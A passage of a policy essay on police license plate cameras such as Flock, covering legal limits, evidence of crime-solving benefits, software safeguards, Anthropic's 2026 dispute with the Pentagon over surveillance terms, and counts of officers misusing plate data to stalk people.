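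Flock responds to such errors by saying that an alert is "a lead, not a conclusion," and that people report fewer than nine errors per million alerts. That figure leaves out unreported errors and cases like hers, in which the camera correctly recorded where her car was but investigators drew the wrong conclusion.

### Laws already on the books

Most police departments forbid searches for personal reasons, and many treat them as grounds for dismissal. At least eight states have made misuse of plate readers a crime, and 13 require departments to audit their officers' use, according to figures from New York University's Policing Project cited by the Post. Some officers have received heavy sentences, including a former California deputy who got six years in prison after using Flock to stalk his former fiancée, though his ten convictions also covered other conduct. An officer in Orange City, Florida,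 received five years of probation and a $618 fine.

These penalties show that legislatures and prosecutors can deal with personal misuse, but most states still have no audit requirement. Defenders of routine warrantless searches say the Constitution allows them, and they can cite a federal judge's ruling against residents who sued Norfolk, Virginia, over its license plate cameras. Wheeler (2026) reports that ruling in *License Plate Reader Searches Should Require a Warrant*. He is a criminologist who regularly works with police departments, but he served as an expert witness for the residents and still thinks officers should need a warrant to search stored plate data. A ruling that a practice is constitutional does not make it good policy, and legislatures can set stricter limits.

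National-security officials make a broader claim, that mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal. Pentagon officials relied on it in 2026 when they insisted that the AI company Anthropic permit "all lawful uses" of its models. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act does make it a crime for officials to conduct electronic surveillance that no statute authorizes, and its Section 702 forbids the government to target Americans. The Privacy Act of 1974 limits the records federal agencies may keep on how people exercise their First Amendment rights. An official who ordered a whole city wiretapped would be breaking several laws, so it is reasonable to ask what another would add.

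But none of these laws bans mass surveillance as such. Each covers particular methods, targets or records, and each has exceptions. For example, the Privacy Act's limit does not apply to records within the scope of an authorized law enforcement activity. An agency could therefore learn a great deal about millions of people by combining records it can lawfully obtain. The assurance that mass surveillance is illegal is strong for intercepted phone calls but much weaker for stored location data.

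Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, argued in The Washington Post in December 2005 that collecting and processing data by machine does not in itself invade privacy, because a computer is not a sentient being. He was writing days after the public learned that the National Security Agency had been intercepting Americans' international communications without warrants. Posner reasoned that intelligence agencies gather far more than people could read, so computers sift it first, and officers see only the small part that might matter. If he is right, automation can protect privacy by keeping people from seeing most private information, and the law should concentrate on when a person looks at the data.

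The law professor Daniel Solove replied to such arguments in *"I've Got Nothing to Hide" and Other Misunderstandings of Privacy* (2007). He held that being seen by another person is only one kind of privacy harm. Combining scattered facts can reveal things that no single record shows, an agency can reuse information for purposes its subject never agreed to, and people can't correct files they aren't allowed to see. These problems come from the power that a database's holder has over the people in it, which exists before anyone opens a file.

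Posner's argument works well for a camera that checks each plate against a list of stolen cars and immediately deletes the plates that don't match, because it leaves no record of other drivers for a curious officer to search. The argument is weaker for a system that stores every sighting for weeks, because someone may later read any of them, and the driver can't know which. Even without a human reader, an automatic check can harm an innocent driver if a false match sends police after them. Posner was right that a human search adds a further intrusion, but it doesn't follow that storing the data is harmless.

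### Solved crimes and lives

The most serious objection to strict limits is that they would leave crimes unsolved and people in danger. Independent studies have tested parts of this claim, mostly for car theft.

The early experiments put plate readers on patrol cars. Lum, Hibdon and colleagues (2011), in *License Plate Reader (LPR) Police Patrols in Crime Hot Spots*, randomly chose which of 30 high-crime locations in two jurisdictions received plate-reader patrols, and found no detectable effect on car theft. A trial in Arizona led to more arrests and more recovered cars, but thefts did not fall. Networks like Flock's use fixed cameras that record a road all day, so these results are weak evidence about them.

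*The Impacts of Large-Scale License Plate Reader Deployment on Criminal Investigations* (Koper and Lum, 2019) studied a city that had installed nearly 100 fixed readers. It used survival analysis, which tracks how long each case stays open, to test whether detectives closed cases more often or sooner. Police solved a larger share of robberies and car thefts, particularly where the cameras were concentrated, but the gains were no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for other factors.

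*An Evaluation of a Major Expansion in Automated License Plate Reader* (Shjarback and Sarkos, 2025) compared crime trends before and after Atlantic City, New Jersey, expanded its use of license plate readers. The city is a convenient place for such a study because it lies on an island and police could put readers at every entrance and exit. The study found fewer shootings, vehicle thefts and property crimes after the expansion, but no reduction in violent crime overall.

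The largest study is a 2026 working paper by Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams, criminologists who used to be police officers. They compared 216 agencies that installed Flock cameras at different times with agencies that did not. They report in City Journal that vehicle theft fell about 11 percent in the year after the first camera went live and that clearances by arrest rose about 16 percent. Police nationally cleared 8.2 percent of vehicle thefts by arrest in 2023. A 16 percent rise would bring that figure to about 9.5 percent, or roughly one more arrest for every 75 stolen cars.

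West (2026), in *ALPRs and Vehicle Theft*, urges caution about both results. He works for the Institute for Justice, which is suing over these cameras, but his main criticism draws on a problem that Mourtgos and Adams also acknowledge, which is that arrests began rising in the three months before the cameras went live. Departments often buy cameras as part of a wider push against car theft, which may explain some of the gain. West also notes that vehicle theft fell only 5.2 percent relative to other property crime. Together, the two estimates imply that other property crime fell too, by around 6 percent, so something besides the cameras may have contributed. Flock supplied the installation data but says it neither funded the study nor shaped its design.

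Research on other surveillance tools also finds some benefit. Eric Piza and colleagues (2019) pooled four decades of studies of closed-circuit cameras and found that crime fell about 13 percent more in places with cameras than in comparison areas. The effect was largest in parking lots, and they found no significant effect on violent crime. For face recognition, Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues (2024) compared 268 American cities over more than two decades and linked police adoption of the technology to lower homicide rates. This finding is the most relevant to saving lives, but it needs to be replicated before it guides policy, because cities that adopt face recognition early may differ from others in ways a statistical model doesn't capture.

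Vendors claim much more. Flock has said its cameras are "instrumental in solving 10 percent of reported crime" in the United States. Johnny Nhan, one of two academics who oversaw the study behind that claim, later said he "would have done things much differently," according to 404 Media's *Let's Talk About the Flock Study That Says It Solves Crime*. Flock's figure of a million cases a year first referred to investigations the company supported, and later to crimes it helped solve.

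Flock Safety also estimates that its technology helps police find about 10,000 missing people a year, with a plausible range of 8,000 to 19,600. The company got that range by recalculating the estimate many times with different mixes of agencies. The range measures how much the estimate depends on which agencies are in the sample, but not how many of these people police would have found without the cameras. Some rescues surely depended on a plate alert, but nobody has a good estimate of how many.

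Rosalsky (2026), in *San Francisco's car crime has plunged. How much credit does Flock deserve?*, examines city leaders' claim that AI-powered cameras helped drive a dramatic fall in car crime there. Vehicle theft has been falling across the country, so some of the drop would probably have happened without the cameras, and a before-and-after comparison isn't enough to measure their effect. Lum, Koper and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Cost-Effectiveness of New Technologies in Policing*, conclude from a review of plate-reader studies that any technology's effect depends heavily on how an agency uses it.

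The evidence supports a modest benefit against car theft, and perhaps a larger one in some places. But none of these studies measures how much a legal limit would reduce that benefit, because they compare having cameras with not having them. To find out, a study would have to compare departments that search freely with departments that need approval.

Some limits would probably hinder police very little. Flock found in its own analysis that when police search without a full plate, they do so within a week more than 90 percent of the time, so a seven-day retention limit would affect few of those searches. At the Senate hearing, Alasdair Whitney, the Institute for Justice's legislative counsel, said that nothing in his group's model bill "would stop law enforcement from finding a missing child or a stolen car." The bill would generally require a warrant for historical location data and put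 looser limits on current data. It largely addresses Quinn's worry about active threats, as long as the emergency exceptions work quickly, but it doesn't help a detective with only a partial plate and no suspect yet. A warrant rule would keep police from solving some of those cases, and nobody has measured how many.

An outside audit would mostly avoid that drawback because it doesn't delay the search. Mourtgos and Adams, who have the best evidence of the cameras' benefits, want one. They point out that the FBI has audited the agencies that use its databases for decades and can cut off those that break the rules, but that no equivalent exists for plate readers. Chuck Wexler, director of the Police Executive Research Forum, a policing think tank, also wants a balance but expects it to come from department policy.

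Police also have a practical reason to accept outside checks. More than 50 agencies or jurisdictions canceled, suspended or rejected Flock contracts or turned off their cameras in the first seven and a half months of 2026, according to a tracker run by the campaign group DeFlock. City Journal's *Police Tech's PR Problem*, a newsletter sympathetic to the technology, argues that police can have it only with strong safeguards. A department that loses its cameras because residents don't trust it can no longer use them in any investigation, including those an auditor would have approved.

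## The case that law alone is not enough

Some people who worry about surveillance doubt that a statute will contain it. A later government can repeal the law, and officials have sometimes ignored laws still in force. Some of these skeptics propose collecting less data, while others would write the limits into software or rely on AI developers to refuse certain work.

### Collecting less data

The rules on searching a database can change much faster than the data in it is deleted. In 2024 President Biden issued a memorandum on AI in national security, with a framework of safeguards. The Trump administration rescinded both on June 5, 2026, according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*. The replacement requires agencies to respect civil liberties and privacy law when they use AI, with no detail on how. The example is better evidence about executive policy than about law,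 since a president can withdraw a memorandum without the vote of Congress needed to repeal a statute. But control of Congress also changes, and a new majority could repeal a statute that limits searches.

Repealing a legal limit on surveillance matters much more when the data already exists. If a city drops its limits on searching license plate records, officers can search every stored record that same day. If it lifts a ban on plate cameras, it has to buy and install them first, and they will never show where anyone drove before they were installed. This is the best argument for not collecting the data, and it holds even if the current government is trustworthy.

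John Peluso, a policy analyst at the conservative group Advancing American Freedom, makes a related case in the Washington Examiner's *Why Anthropic is suing the Pentagon*. He notes that gun-rights groups oppose a registry of gun owners, yet the government could assemble one by collecting data in bulk and analyzing it with AI. He thinks the most effective protection is to keep such data off the market, because "what can be done will eventually be done." That goes too far, since governments don't do everything they can. But his argument needs only the weaker claim that, over several decades, at least one administration is likely to try. His remedy still depends on law, because he looks to Congress to act.

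City councils can do little about phone data, but they decide whether to have plate cameras, and in the second half of 2026 several voted to get rid of them. In August the council in Fort Wayne, Indiana, voted 8–0 to stop using them after weeks of study and public comment, according to Green (2026) in *Fort Wayne City Council rejects Flock camera contract*. Plymouth, Minnesota, voted in September to drop its cameras because of concerns about data privacy, Kelley (2026) reports in *Plymouth is latest Minnesota city to ditch Flock cameras*. Newburgh, New York, ended its contract the same month after months of emotional debate, according to Guerra (2026) in *Newburgh City Council votes to end Flock contract*.

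Suspected misuse played a part in two larger cities' decisions to drop their Flock contracts. San Diego's council voted unanimously on November 16 to end its contract. Several members had changed their positions around the time the city discovered that an officer may have used the cameras to track a domestic violence victim, according to a local NBC report that the advocacy group PANA republished as *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026). In Columbus, Ohio, the council president announced on December 2 that the city would let its contract expire. He cited broken public trust and unresolved privacy concerns, after a year of misuse allegations, according to Focal News' *Columbus City Council Closes Door on Flock License Plate Reader Contract* (2026).

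A better-run system might have answered most of these complaints, but perhaps not the worries in Albany, California. The city's Flock contract was about to expire, and on September 8 the council declined to sign a new one with Motorola for fewer cameras. *Flock is out* (Aleksey, 2026) reports that the decision came amid concerns about surveillance, particularly around immigration. California already forbids its police to share plate data across state lines, so people who feared immigration enforcement presumably doubted that the law would keep the data from federal agents.

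After a city cancels its camera contract, cameras in neighboring towns still record the same drivers, and a later council can sign a new contract. The city also loses whatever help the cameras gave in recovering stolen cars and finding missing people.

### Limits inside the software

A city that keeps its cameras can still change what the software lets officers do. Technical limits are meant to block improper searches that a written policy only forbids.

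Mandatory case numbers are the simplest such limit. In the weakest version, the software accepts any text as a case number. A stronger version checks the number against the department's records and rejects the search if the case doesn't exist, is closed or belongs to someone else. The strictest version would also require the plate to appear in the case file. An officer can still get around that by opening a false case or adding a plate to a real one, but doing so creates a second false record, which makes him easier to prosecute. The strictest version would also block a detective who has a description of a car but no plate, so the department would need an exception that a dishonest officer would use.

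An officer can get around short retention by saving copies. Someone who searches for a plate every week and keeps the results will have a year of sightings after 52 searches, even if the system deletes sightings after seven days. The Milwaukee officer accused of tracking two people averaged about three searches a day, so a seven-day limit would have hidden almost nothing from him. The limit protects people far better against an official who becomes interested in them later, such as a new mayor who wants to know who drove to a protest last spring. The exception for evidence weakens this protection, because anyone who can attach sightings to a case can keep them.

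With two-person approval, a search runs only after a second employee agrees to it. This works better if software picks that employee at random than if the officer does. Suppose one colleague in ten would approve anything without asking. An officer who can choose his approver will go to that colleague every time. With random selection, he succeeds on one try in ten, and the other nine tries leave a witness who may wonder why he asked. Even random selection fails in a very small department or a corrupt one. In Creve Coeur, where the chief and his deputy allegedly stalked the same woman, each could have approved the other's searches. A rural department may also have only one officer on duty at night, so it would need an approver elsewhere or an emergency override.

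A match-only search protects the most people, because the system discards every plate that isn't on a wanted list. Cryptography can extend this protection to records that two agencies hold separately. In one method, private set intersection, each agency scrambles its own list with its own secret key, then uses that key to scramble the other agency's already scrambled list. Plates on both lists end up as identical strings, so the agencies can find the matches without reading the rest of each other's lists. Without secret keys, anyone could scramble every possible plate and look up the results. Seven letters and digits allow only about 78 billion combinations, which a modern graphics card can work through in under a minute.

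But a match-only system still depends on which plates are on its list. If an officer adds his former partner's plate, the system will alert him whenever she passes a camera. An outside check on additions to the list would therefore matter more than any check on searches. Police could also no longer look up which cars were near a robbery, one of the more valuable uses of stored plates.

Someone at the agency or the vendor can usually turn all of these controls off. The federal government's 2024 framework, for example, covers "commercially available information", its name for personal data that anyone can buy. The framework lists useful controls, including restricted access, written justification and the deletion of Americans' information, but Just Security points out that each agency decides which of them it needs.

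### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, tested how far a developer's refusal can go. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not enforce these limits technologically and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

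In fall 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove its restrictions on the use of Claude and permit "all lawful uses." The company gave up most of them but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an any-lawful-use clause. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24, called the company's concerns "understandable," and gave it until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Hegseth said that if the company refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

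A supply chain risk designation lets the government exclude a company from defense contracts because its products might allow spying or sabotage. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused the demand and observed that the two threats contradicted each other, since one was based on Claude being a danger and the other on its being essential. At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military.

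Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it due process. Her evidence included the fact that the Pentagon kept negotiating a contract with Anthropic right after blacklisting it as a security threat, and told the company "we are very close here."

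The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation 2–1 on September 25. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defense work (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still pending in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

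Meanwhile the Pentagon found other suppliers. In May 2026 it announced deals with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use."

### Whether a company should set the limit

Anthropic objected to domestic surveillance partly on technical grounds, telling the Pentagon that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. Amodei's public argument was about the law. Agencies can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine these scattered records into a picture of a person's whole life. To the extent that this is legal, he wrote, the law has not caught up with AI. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

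Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal," according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. If that is so, the restriction would hardly have limited the Pentagon, and its refusal to accept the term seems odd. One explanation is that a vague contract term can leave commanders unsure what they may do. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides had already disagreed over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an ongoing overseas operation, and that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.

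The appeals court also thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude's design to block tasks the company disliked. Lin gave this fear little weight, because Anthropic has no access to Claude once the Pentagon has deployed it. That is a good reason not to fear sabotage, but a weaker reason not to worry about later versions, which Anthropic would still design.

The most important objection for other developers is that voters can remove a president who misuses surveillance, but have no such power over a company's chief executive. The appeals court's majority held that the president and the secretary must "determine how best to balance the competing risks." Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security told Axios that it is "completely reasonable" for the Pentagon to want full control of its tools within the law. People who admire Anthropic's refusal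 might not admire a company that refused to support a policy they had voted for.

A company's refusal to sell is not a veto, however, as long as the government can buy elsewhere, and Anthropic and Judge Lin both accepted that the Pentagon could. The refusal comes closer to a veto when no other product is as good. Steven Levy, a journalist at WIRED, said in WBUR's *Why the Pentagon wants AI without guardrails* that people in the military preferred Claude to the model from Elon Musk's xAI, which they considered less reliable. Private refusal therefore restrains the government most when there is no good substitute, which is also when the democratic objection is strongest. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem*, thought that neither the Pentagon nor a company should be writing these rules.

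OpenAI says it kept both the contract and the surveillance limit. It published *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) on February 28, the day after the blacklisting. The contract allows "all lawful purposes," but OpenAI named mass domestic surveillance as one of its red lines. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the two sides agreed to change the wording after a backlash. OpenAI says the added language rules out domestic surveillance of Americans, including through commercially acquired personal data, and that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement to use its services. The deployment is cloud-only, and OpenAI says it can check compliance independently because it runs the safety software itself, including classifiers (programs that flag forbidden uses).

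On paper this is a stronger limit than Anthropic had, because it explicitly covers purchased data and OpenAI has some means of detecting violations. But its reach still depends on what counts as surveillance. Just Security notes that the government does not regard buying Americans' data, or foreign intelligence programs that sweep up their communications, as mass domestic surveillance. The Intercept (2026) found OpenAI's explanations muddled. If the Pentagon broke the terms, the Americans it had watched probably couldn't enforce the contract, because they aren't parties to it. According to TechRadar, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown thought the new wording dealt with the problem but said that people's safety shouldn't depend on trusting AI companies or spy agencies.

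### The reply from those who want legislation

The Electronic Frontier Foundation supported Anthropic in court but draws much the same lesson as Brown. EFF (2026) argues that Congress has left Americans' privacy to "the whims of private companies" and to closed-door contract talks. The Pentagon had a deal with another supplier within a day of blacklisting Anthropic, and three months later it had eight. One company's refusal can't do much unless its competitors refuse too.

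In *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?*, Irion (2026) also expects contract terms to fail and points out that they protect only people in the United States. She thinks limits hardwired into the model would be a reliable deterrent, but that companies won't add them because doing so would be bad for business. Even if one company did, an agency could pick a different model, including one that anyone can download and retrain.

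Statutes can fail too, but they are harder to undo than most of the alternatives. The table shows who can remove each limit and what officials could search immediately afterward.

| Limit | Who can remove it | What officials can search at once |
|---|---|---|
| No cameras | The city council | Nothing |
| Seven-day retention | The agency, in its settings | The last seven days |
| Required case number or second approver | The agency or the vendor | Everything in storage |
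| AI developer's terms of use | The agency, by changing supplier | Everything the agency holds |
| Presidential memorandum | The next president | Everything the agencies hold |
| Federal statute on searches | Congress, in a public vote | Everything the agencies hold |

A statute limiting searches is the hardest of these safeguards to repeal, but whoever repeals it can still search the stored data. A statute that also required rapid deletion would be nearly as hard to repeal and would leave much less data to search. Strover (2026), in *The Anthropic Pentagon Standoff and the Limits of Corporate Ethics*, adds that regulation alone may invite new violations unless the public can hold officials to account.

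Supporters of legislation have the better argument about what would last, but Congress has not passed the law they want. Meanwhile, Anthropic's refusal publicized a demand that the Pentagon had first made in private negotiations, and within days OpenAI had added wording on purchased data to its own contract.

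## How often officers misuse the data they can search

How badly new laws are needed depends partly on how common personal misuse is. Nobody has a reliable national figure, and no American agency collects one. Auditors, reporters and lawyers have made several partial counts since 2013, but each result depends a good deal on the method used.

### Driver and criminal records

Before plate readers were common, officers looked people up in driver's license files and criminal records. The Associated Press' *Across US, Police Officers Abuse Confidential Databases* (2016) provides the widest count of that kind of misuse. Reporters requested records from all 50 states and about three dozen of the largest police departments. From 2013 through 2015, employees who had misused databases lost their jobs, resigned or served suspensions more than 325 times. More than 250 other cases ended in a reprimand,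 counseling or another lesser penalty, and in more than 90 the records did not specify the penalty. The total was at least 665 cases in three years, or about 220 a year.

Officers ran many of the searches because of romances or quarrels. A marshal in Mancos, Colorado, asked his co-workers to check the plates of every white pickup they saw, because his girlfriend was seeing a man who drove one. Officers ran other searches only out of curiosity. A Miami-Dade officer admitted looking up dozens of officers and celebrities, including LeBron James.

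The true number was almost certainly higher, because some departments produced no records and some states refused to release theirs or did not fully track misuse. Florida reported about 400 violations involving one driver database in 2014 and 2015, while Indiana listed 12 cases of abuse. Florida has roughly three times as many people as Indiana, so most of that gap probably comes from differences in record-keeping. The tally also involved some overcounting, since it included officers who ran their own names for personal reasons and others whose punishment also covered different offenses.

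The Associated Press could not calculate a rate from its total because it did not know how many people had access in the places that sent records. The FBI's national crime database alone handled about 14 million transactions a day, and the bureau did not track how often anyone misused it.

Data from Minnesota come closer to giving a rate of misuse. The Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor's *Law Enforcement’s Use of State Databases* (2013) examined a state website that gives police access to driver's license data. In fiscal year 2012, more than 11,000 law enforcement users ran about 3.8 million queries on it. The state's own investigations from that year found that 88 of these users, or about 0.8 percent, had misused the data.

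This is one of the few figures with both a numerator and a denominator, but it does not measure personal misuse exactly. The auditor counted any use without a permissible purpose, even if it was part of the officer's job and did no harm, so some of the 88 may have had no private motive. But the figure covers only the website, and in early 2012 officers ran more than three times as many queries of the same data through other state systems. The two state divisions that kept the query records did little to monitor them, so there may have been many more people than the 88 who came to the state's attention.

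The same audit found that over half of the users had made queries that appeared questionable. The auditor flagged users who had looked up people with their own name or surname, or who had disproportionately looked up people of one sex. The first flag can catch an officer checking on a relative, and the second an officer browsing photographs of women.

Both flags also catch a lot of ordinary work. The average user ran about 345 queries in the year. If one driver in 1,000 shares an officer's surname, 345 random queries have about a 29 percent chance of including at least one such driver. If one in 100 does, the chance is about 97 percent, and surnames such as Johnson and Anderson are very common in Minnesota. As for the second flag, most people police arrest are men, so an officer can easily look up far more men than women without doing anything improper.

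The flags also miss some misuse. An officer who looks up an ex-girlfriend twice, among hundreds of routine queries, is unlikely to trigger either one. The "over half" figure therefore counts people whose searches someone should check, and it does not measure the share of officers who abuse the system.

The number of database violations reported in California in 2023 is a poor measure of personal misuse, because one agency's background checks account for most of it. According to state records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained, agencies reported 7,275 violations of the rules on the state's police databases that year. Of these, 6,789 came from the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department, whose staff had used the system to check people applying to carry concealed guns. The rules forbid that use, but the employees were doing their jobs, not spying on people they knew, so the checks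 are closer to function creep than to personal misuse. Without them the total falls by 93 percent, to 486, and some of the remaining violations may also be breaches of procedure.

### Counts of plate-reader misuse

The two main counts of license plate reader misuse rely on cases that have already become public. By August 2026, The Washington Post had found in police and court records at least 50 law enforcement officers whom authorities had charged with or accused of unauthorized use. In 26 of the cases, investigators or prosecutors said the officer had spied on a wife, girlfriend or ex, an ex's new partner, or a woman the officer wanted to meet. In others, they had not specified whom the officer was watching.

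The Institute for Justice searches more widely, collecting incidents from news reports and public records, but it counts only those involving fixed cameras, not cameras on patrol cars. The Post took some of its cases from the institute, and the institute takes cases from the press, so adding the two totals would count many officers twice.

The Institute for Justice's database had more than 140 incidents of misuse when it launched on August 12, 2026. *Database Shows Abuse of License Plate Readers; Police Defend Their Use* (Jarrett, 2026) reported 170 two weeks later. The Institute for Justice had 197 in early September and 279 by mid-October. The count rose because many more people had started looking for misuse, not because misuse had doubled in two months.

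Not all of the 279 are cases of misuse, as a breakdown by the institute's own categories shows.

| Kind of incident | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking a partner, ex, rival or relative | About 80 | A Kentucky officer allegedly searched thousands of times for his child's mother |
| Other personal or unspecified misuse | About 135 | An Ohio officer looked up a driver after the two of them had crashed |
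| Errors by cameras or officers | 36 | In Toledo, a camera read a 7 as a 2 and police held an innocent driver at gunpoint |
| Policy violations, data sharing and the rest | 28 | Agencies outside California searched San Francisco's data 1.6 million times |

Only the first two rows, about 215 incidents, match the usual idea of an employee abusing access. In many second-row cases, the agency has disclosed only that it disciplined someone, and some of these may also involve stalking. In early September the institute listed three police employees in Savannah, Georgia, under non-law-enforcement use. By October it had moved them to the stalking category and added details. One had allegedly run 400 searches for an ex-girlfriend and another acquaintance, a second had allegedly run more than 400 for a romantic rival, and the third had looked for the father of her child.

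The incidents in the database also vary widely in size. The San Francisco entry counts as one incident, and so does an officer's search for a relative's car in Springville, Alabama. Another single entry covers two years of alerts in Roseville, California, where misread plates caused 71 percent of 1,427 alerts for stolen or wanted cars, or about 1,000 errors.

The reported incidents are just as unevenly spread across states. Georgia accounted for 57 of the 170 incidents that Jarrett reported in August, and for about 85 of the 279 by October, although only about 3 percent of Americans live there. Georgia police might misuse the data more often, but the state has also had an unusual number of audits and arrests, which would uncover more of the misuse that occurs.

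### A chief in Georgia and an officer in Florida

Michael Steffman, who searched for Marci Bakely and her daughter, was the police chief in Braselton, Georgia. According to The Washington Post, he and Bakely met on a dating app in 2022 and broke up in late 2023. Afterward he kept texting her about where she had been. She put up three cameras at her home in case he was parked outside, checked her walls with a hidden-camera detector, and asked a mechanic three times to search her car for trackers.

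In July 2024 he told her he had used a "Flock camera." He called it a lapse and promised not to look again, and she believed he had looked only once. Months later she heard about the website Have I Been Flocked on the local news and entered her plate number. The logs showed that he had searched for her car hundreds of times over about 13 months, sometimes dozens of times a week, and often between midnight and 4 a.m.

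The searches stopped in August 2025, the month she petitioned for a restraining order. The judge denied the petition and suggested she complain to the local sheriff, whose office passed the case to the Georgia Bureau of Investigation. The bureau arrested Steffman in November on charges of stalking, harassment and misuse of license plate readers. He died in April 2026, in what officials said was a suicide, so the evidence was never tested at trial.

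Anyone who read the log could have spotted this pattern without special software, because the chief repeatedly looked up the same plates in the middle of the night. But the people best placed to read the log in Braselton worked for him.

In Niceville, Florida, an internal audit uncovered misuse by a lower-ranking officer, Coty Hall, according to the Institute for Justice. Internal-affairs investigators counted 192 improper searches, some of them to follow a former partner who was also a police officer. She told investigators that he had once texted her what she was wearing on a day when she took her kids to the park. The department fired Hall after his arrest in October 2025. He pleaded no contest to stalking, battery and misuse of a computer system, and received probation.

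The audit led to Hall losing his job and meant the woman did not have to prove everything by herself, but it came after 192 searches. Hall has an obvious reason to claim that misuse was common in Niceville, and the chief who denies it is relying on his own department's audit. In Little Rock, Arkansas, a 2026 audit led to the firing of an officer who had searched for his ex-girlfriend's plates 28 times in ten days.

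### From cases to a rate

To estimate how common misuse is, one needs the number of known cases, the number of people with access, and the share of cases that come to light:

*share of users who misuse the system = known cases ÷ (users × share of cases detected)*

At least rough figures are available for the first two. Flock has about 140,000 active users. The third, the share of cases that come to light, is a guess, and the last column of the table assumes it is one in ten.

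| Count | Known cases | Users | If every case is known | If one in ten is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota driver data, fiscal year 2012 | 88 | 11,000 | 0.8% | 8% |
| All plate-reader incidents, early September 2026 | 197 | 140,000 | 0.14% | 1.4% |
| Personal or unspecified plate-reader misuse, early September | 145 | 140,000 | 0.10% | 1.0% |
| The same, mid-October | 215 | 140,000 | 0.15% | 1.5% |

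About one in 650 Flock users is known to have misused the system. If one case in ten comes to light, the true rate is about one in 65, or about 2,150 people. If only one in 100 does, about 15 percent of all users have misused it, which is hard to believe, but the public record can't rule it out.

The plate-reader percentages are approximate because the incidents and the users are not quite the same group. About ten of the 215 cases involved another vendor's cameras or a system that the institute did not identify. The cases go back to 2021, while the 140,000 users are those using Flock in 2026, so officers who left years ago are counted in the cases but not among the users. An incident can also involve several people, or one person can account for several incidents. In the full list, several sheriff's deputies in Waukesha County, Wisconsin, share a single entry, and one Louisville officer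 appears to account for two. The 197 incidents also include 31 errors and 21 incidents such as policy breaches. The detection rate matters more than any of these problems because it could change the answer tenfold.

Minnesota's confirmed rate is about five times the plate-reader rate, and it covers one year instead of several. If Flock's users misused their system at Minnesota's rate, there would be about 1,100 offenders a year. Part of the difference is due to Minnesota's broader definition of misuse. The rest is probably due more to how misuse is detected than to how often it happens, because the state had records of its own investigations, while the Institute for Justice learns of a case only when it reaches a newspaper or a court. The plate-reader rate also rose by half between early September and mid-October, which no change in police behavior could explain.

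### Why most misuse stays hidden

How easily the audit log reveals misuse depends on what officers type into it. During its lawsuit against Norfolk, Virginia, the Institute for Justice obtained the stated reasons for 230,000 searches over two years. The three most common, "cj," "stolen" and "inv," accounted for nearly a third. A reviewer can check "stolen" against reports of stolen cars, but "inv," which presumably means "investigation," could describe almost anything an officer does. One officer repeatedly entered "la la la la" without anyone noticing.

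Even when officers have good reasons for their searches, the number of searches makes them hard to review. A reviewer who spent one minute on each of Norfolk's searches would need more than 3,800 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work.

Other cities have had problems similar to Norfolk's. In Joplin, Missouri, the group DeFlock Joplin found that 85 percent of searches had a one-word reason and less than 3 percent were linked to a criminal case. The Houston Chronicle found little or no justification for the overwhelming majority of searches by Houston police. TechSpot's *Records show police justified Flock license plate searches* (2026) reports entries such as "LMAO" and "idk."

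A logged reason that looks more serious may be no more useful. WDRB, a television station in Louisville, Kentucky, interviewed an Indiana man named Sklar who had found searches of his license plate on Have I Been Flocked. The logged reasons included "PATROL," "Locate" and his own last name. Each search covered between 11,235 and about 98,000 devices around the country. The searches may have had a proper purpose, but neither Sklar nor an auditor could tell from those words.

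Even the name in the log can be wrong, because it identifies the account holder, who may not be the person who ran the search. An Indianapolis officer allegedly used a colleague's login to track his ex-wife more than 1,000 times. Authorities in Oakland County, Michigan, are investigating a former sheriff's deputy for allegedly searching Flock after leaving the job. In 2013, Minnesota's auditor found that some users were still getting into the driver database with passwords from previous employers.

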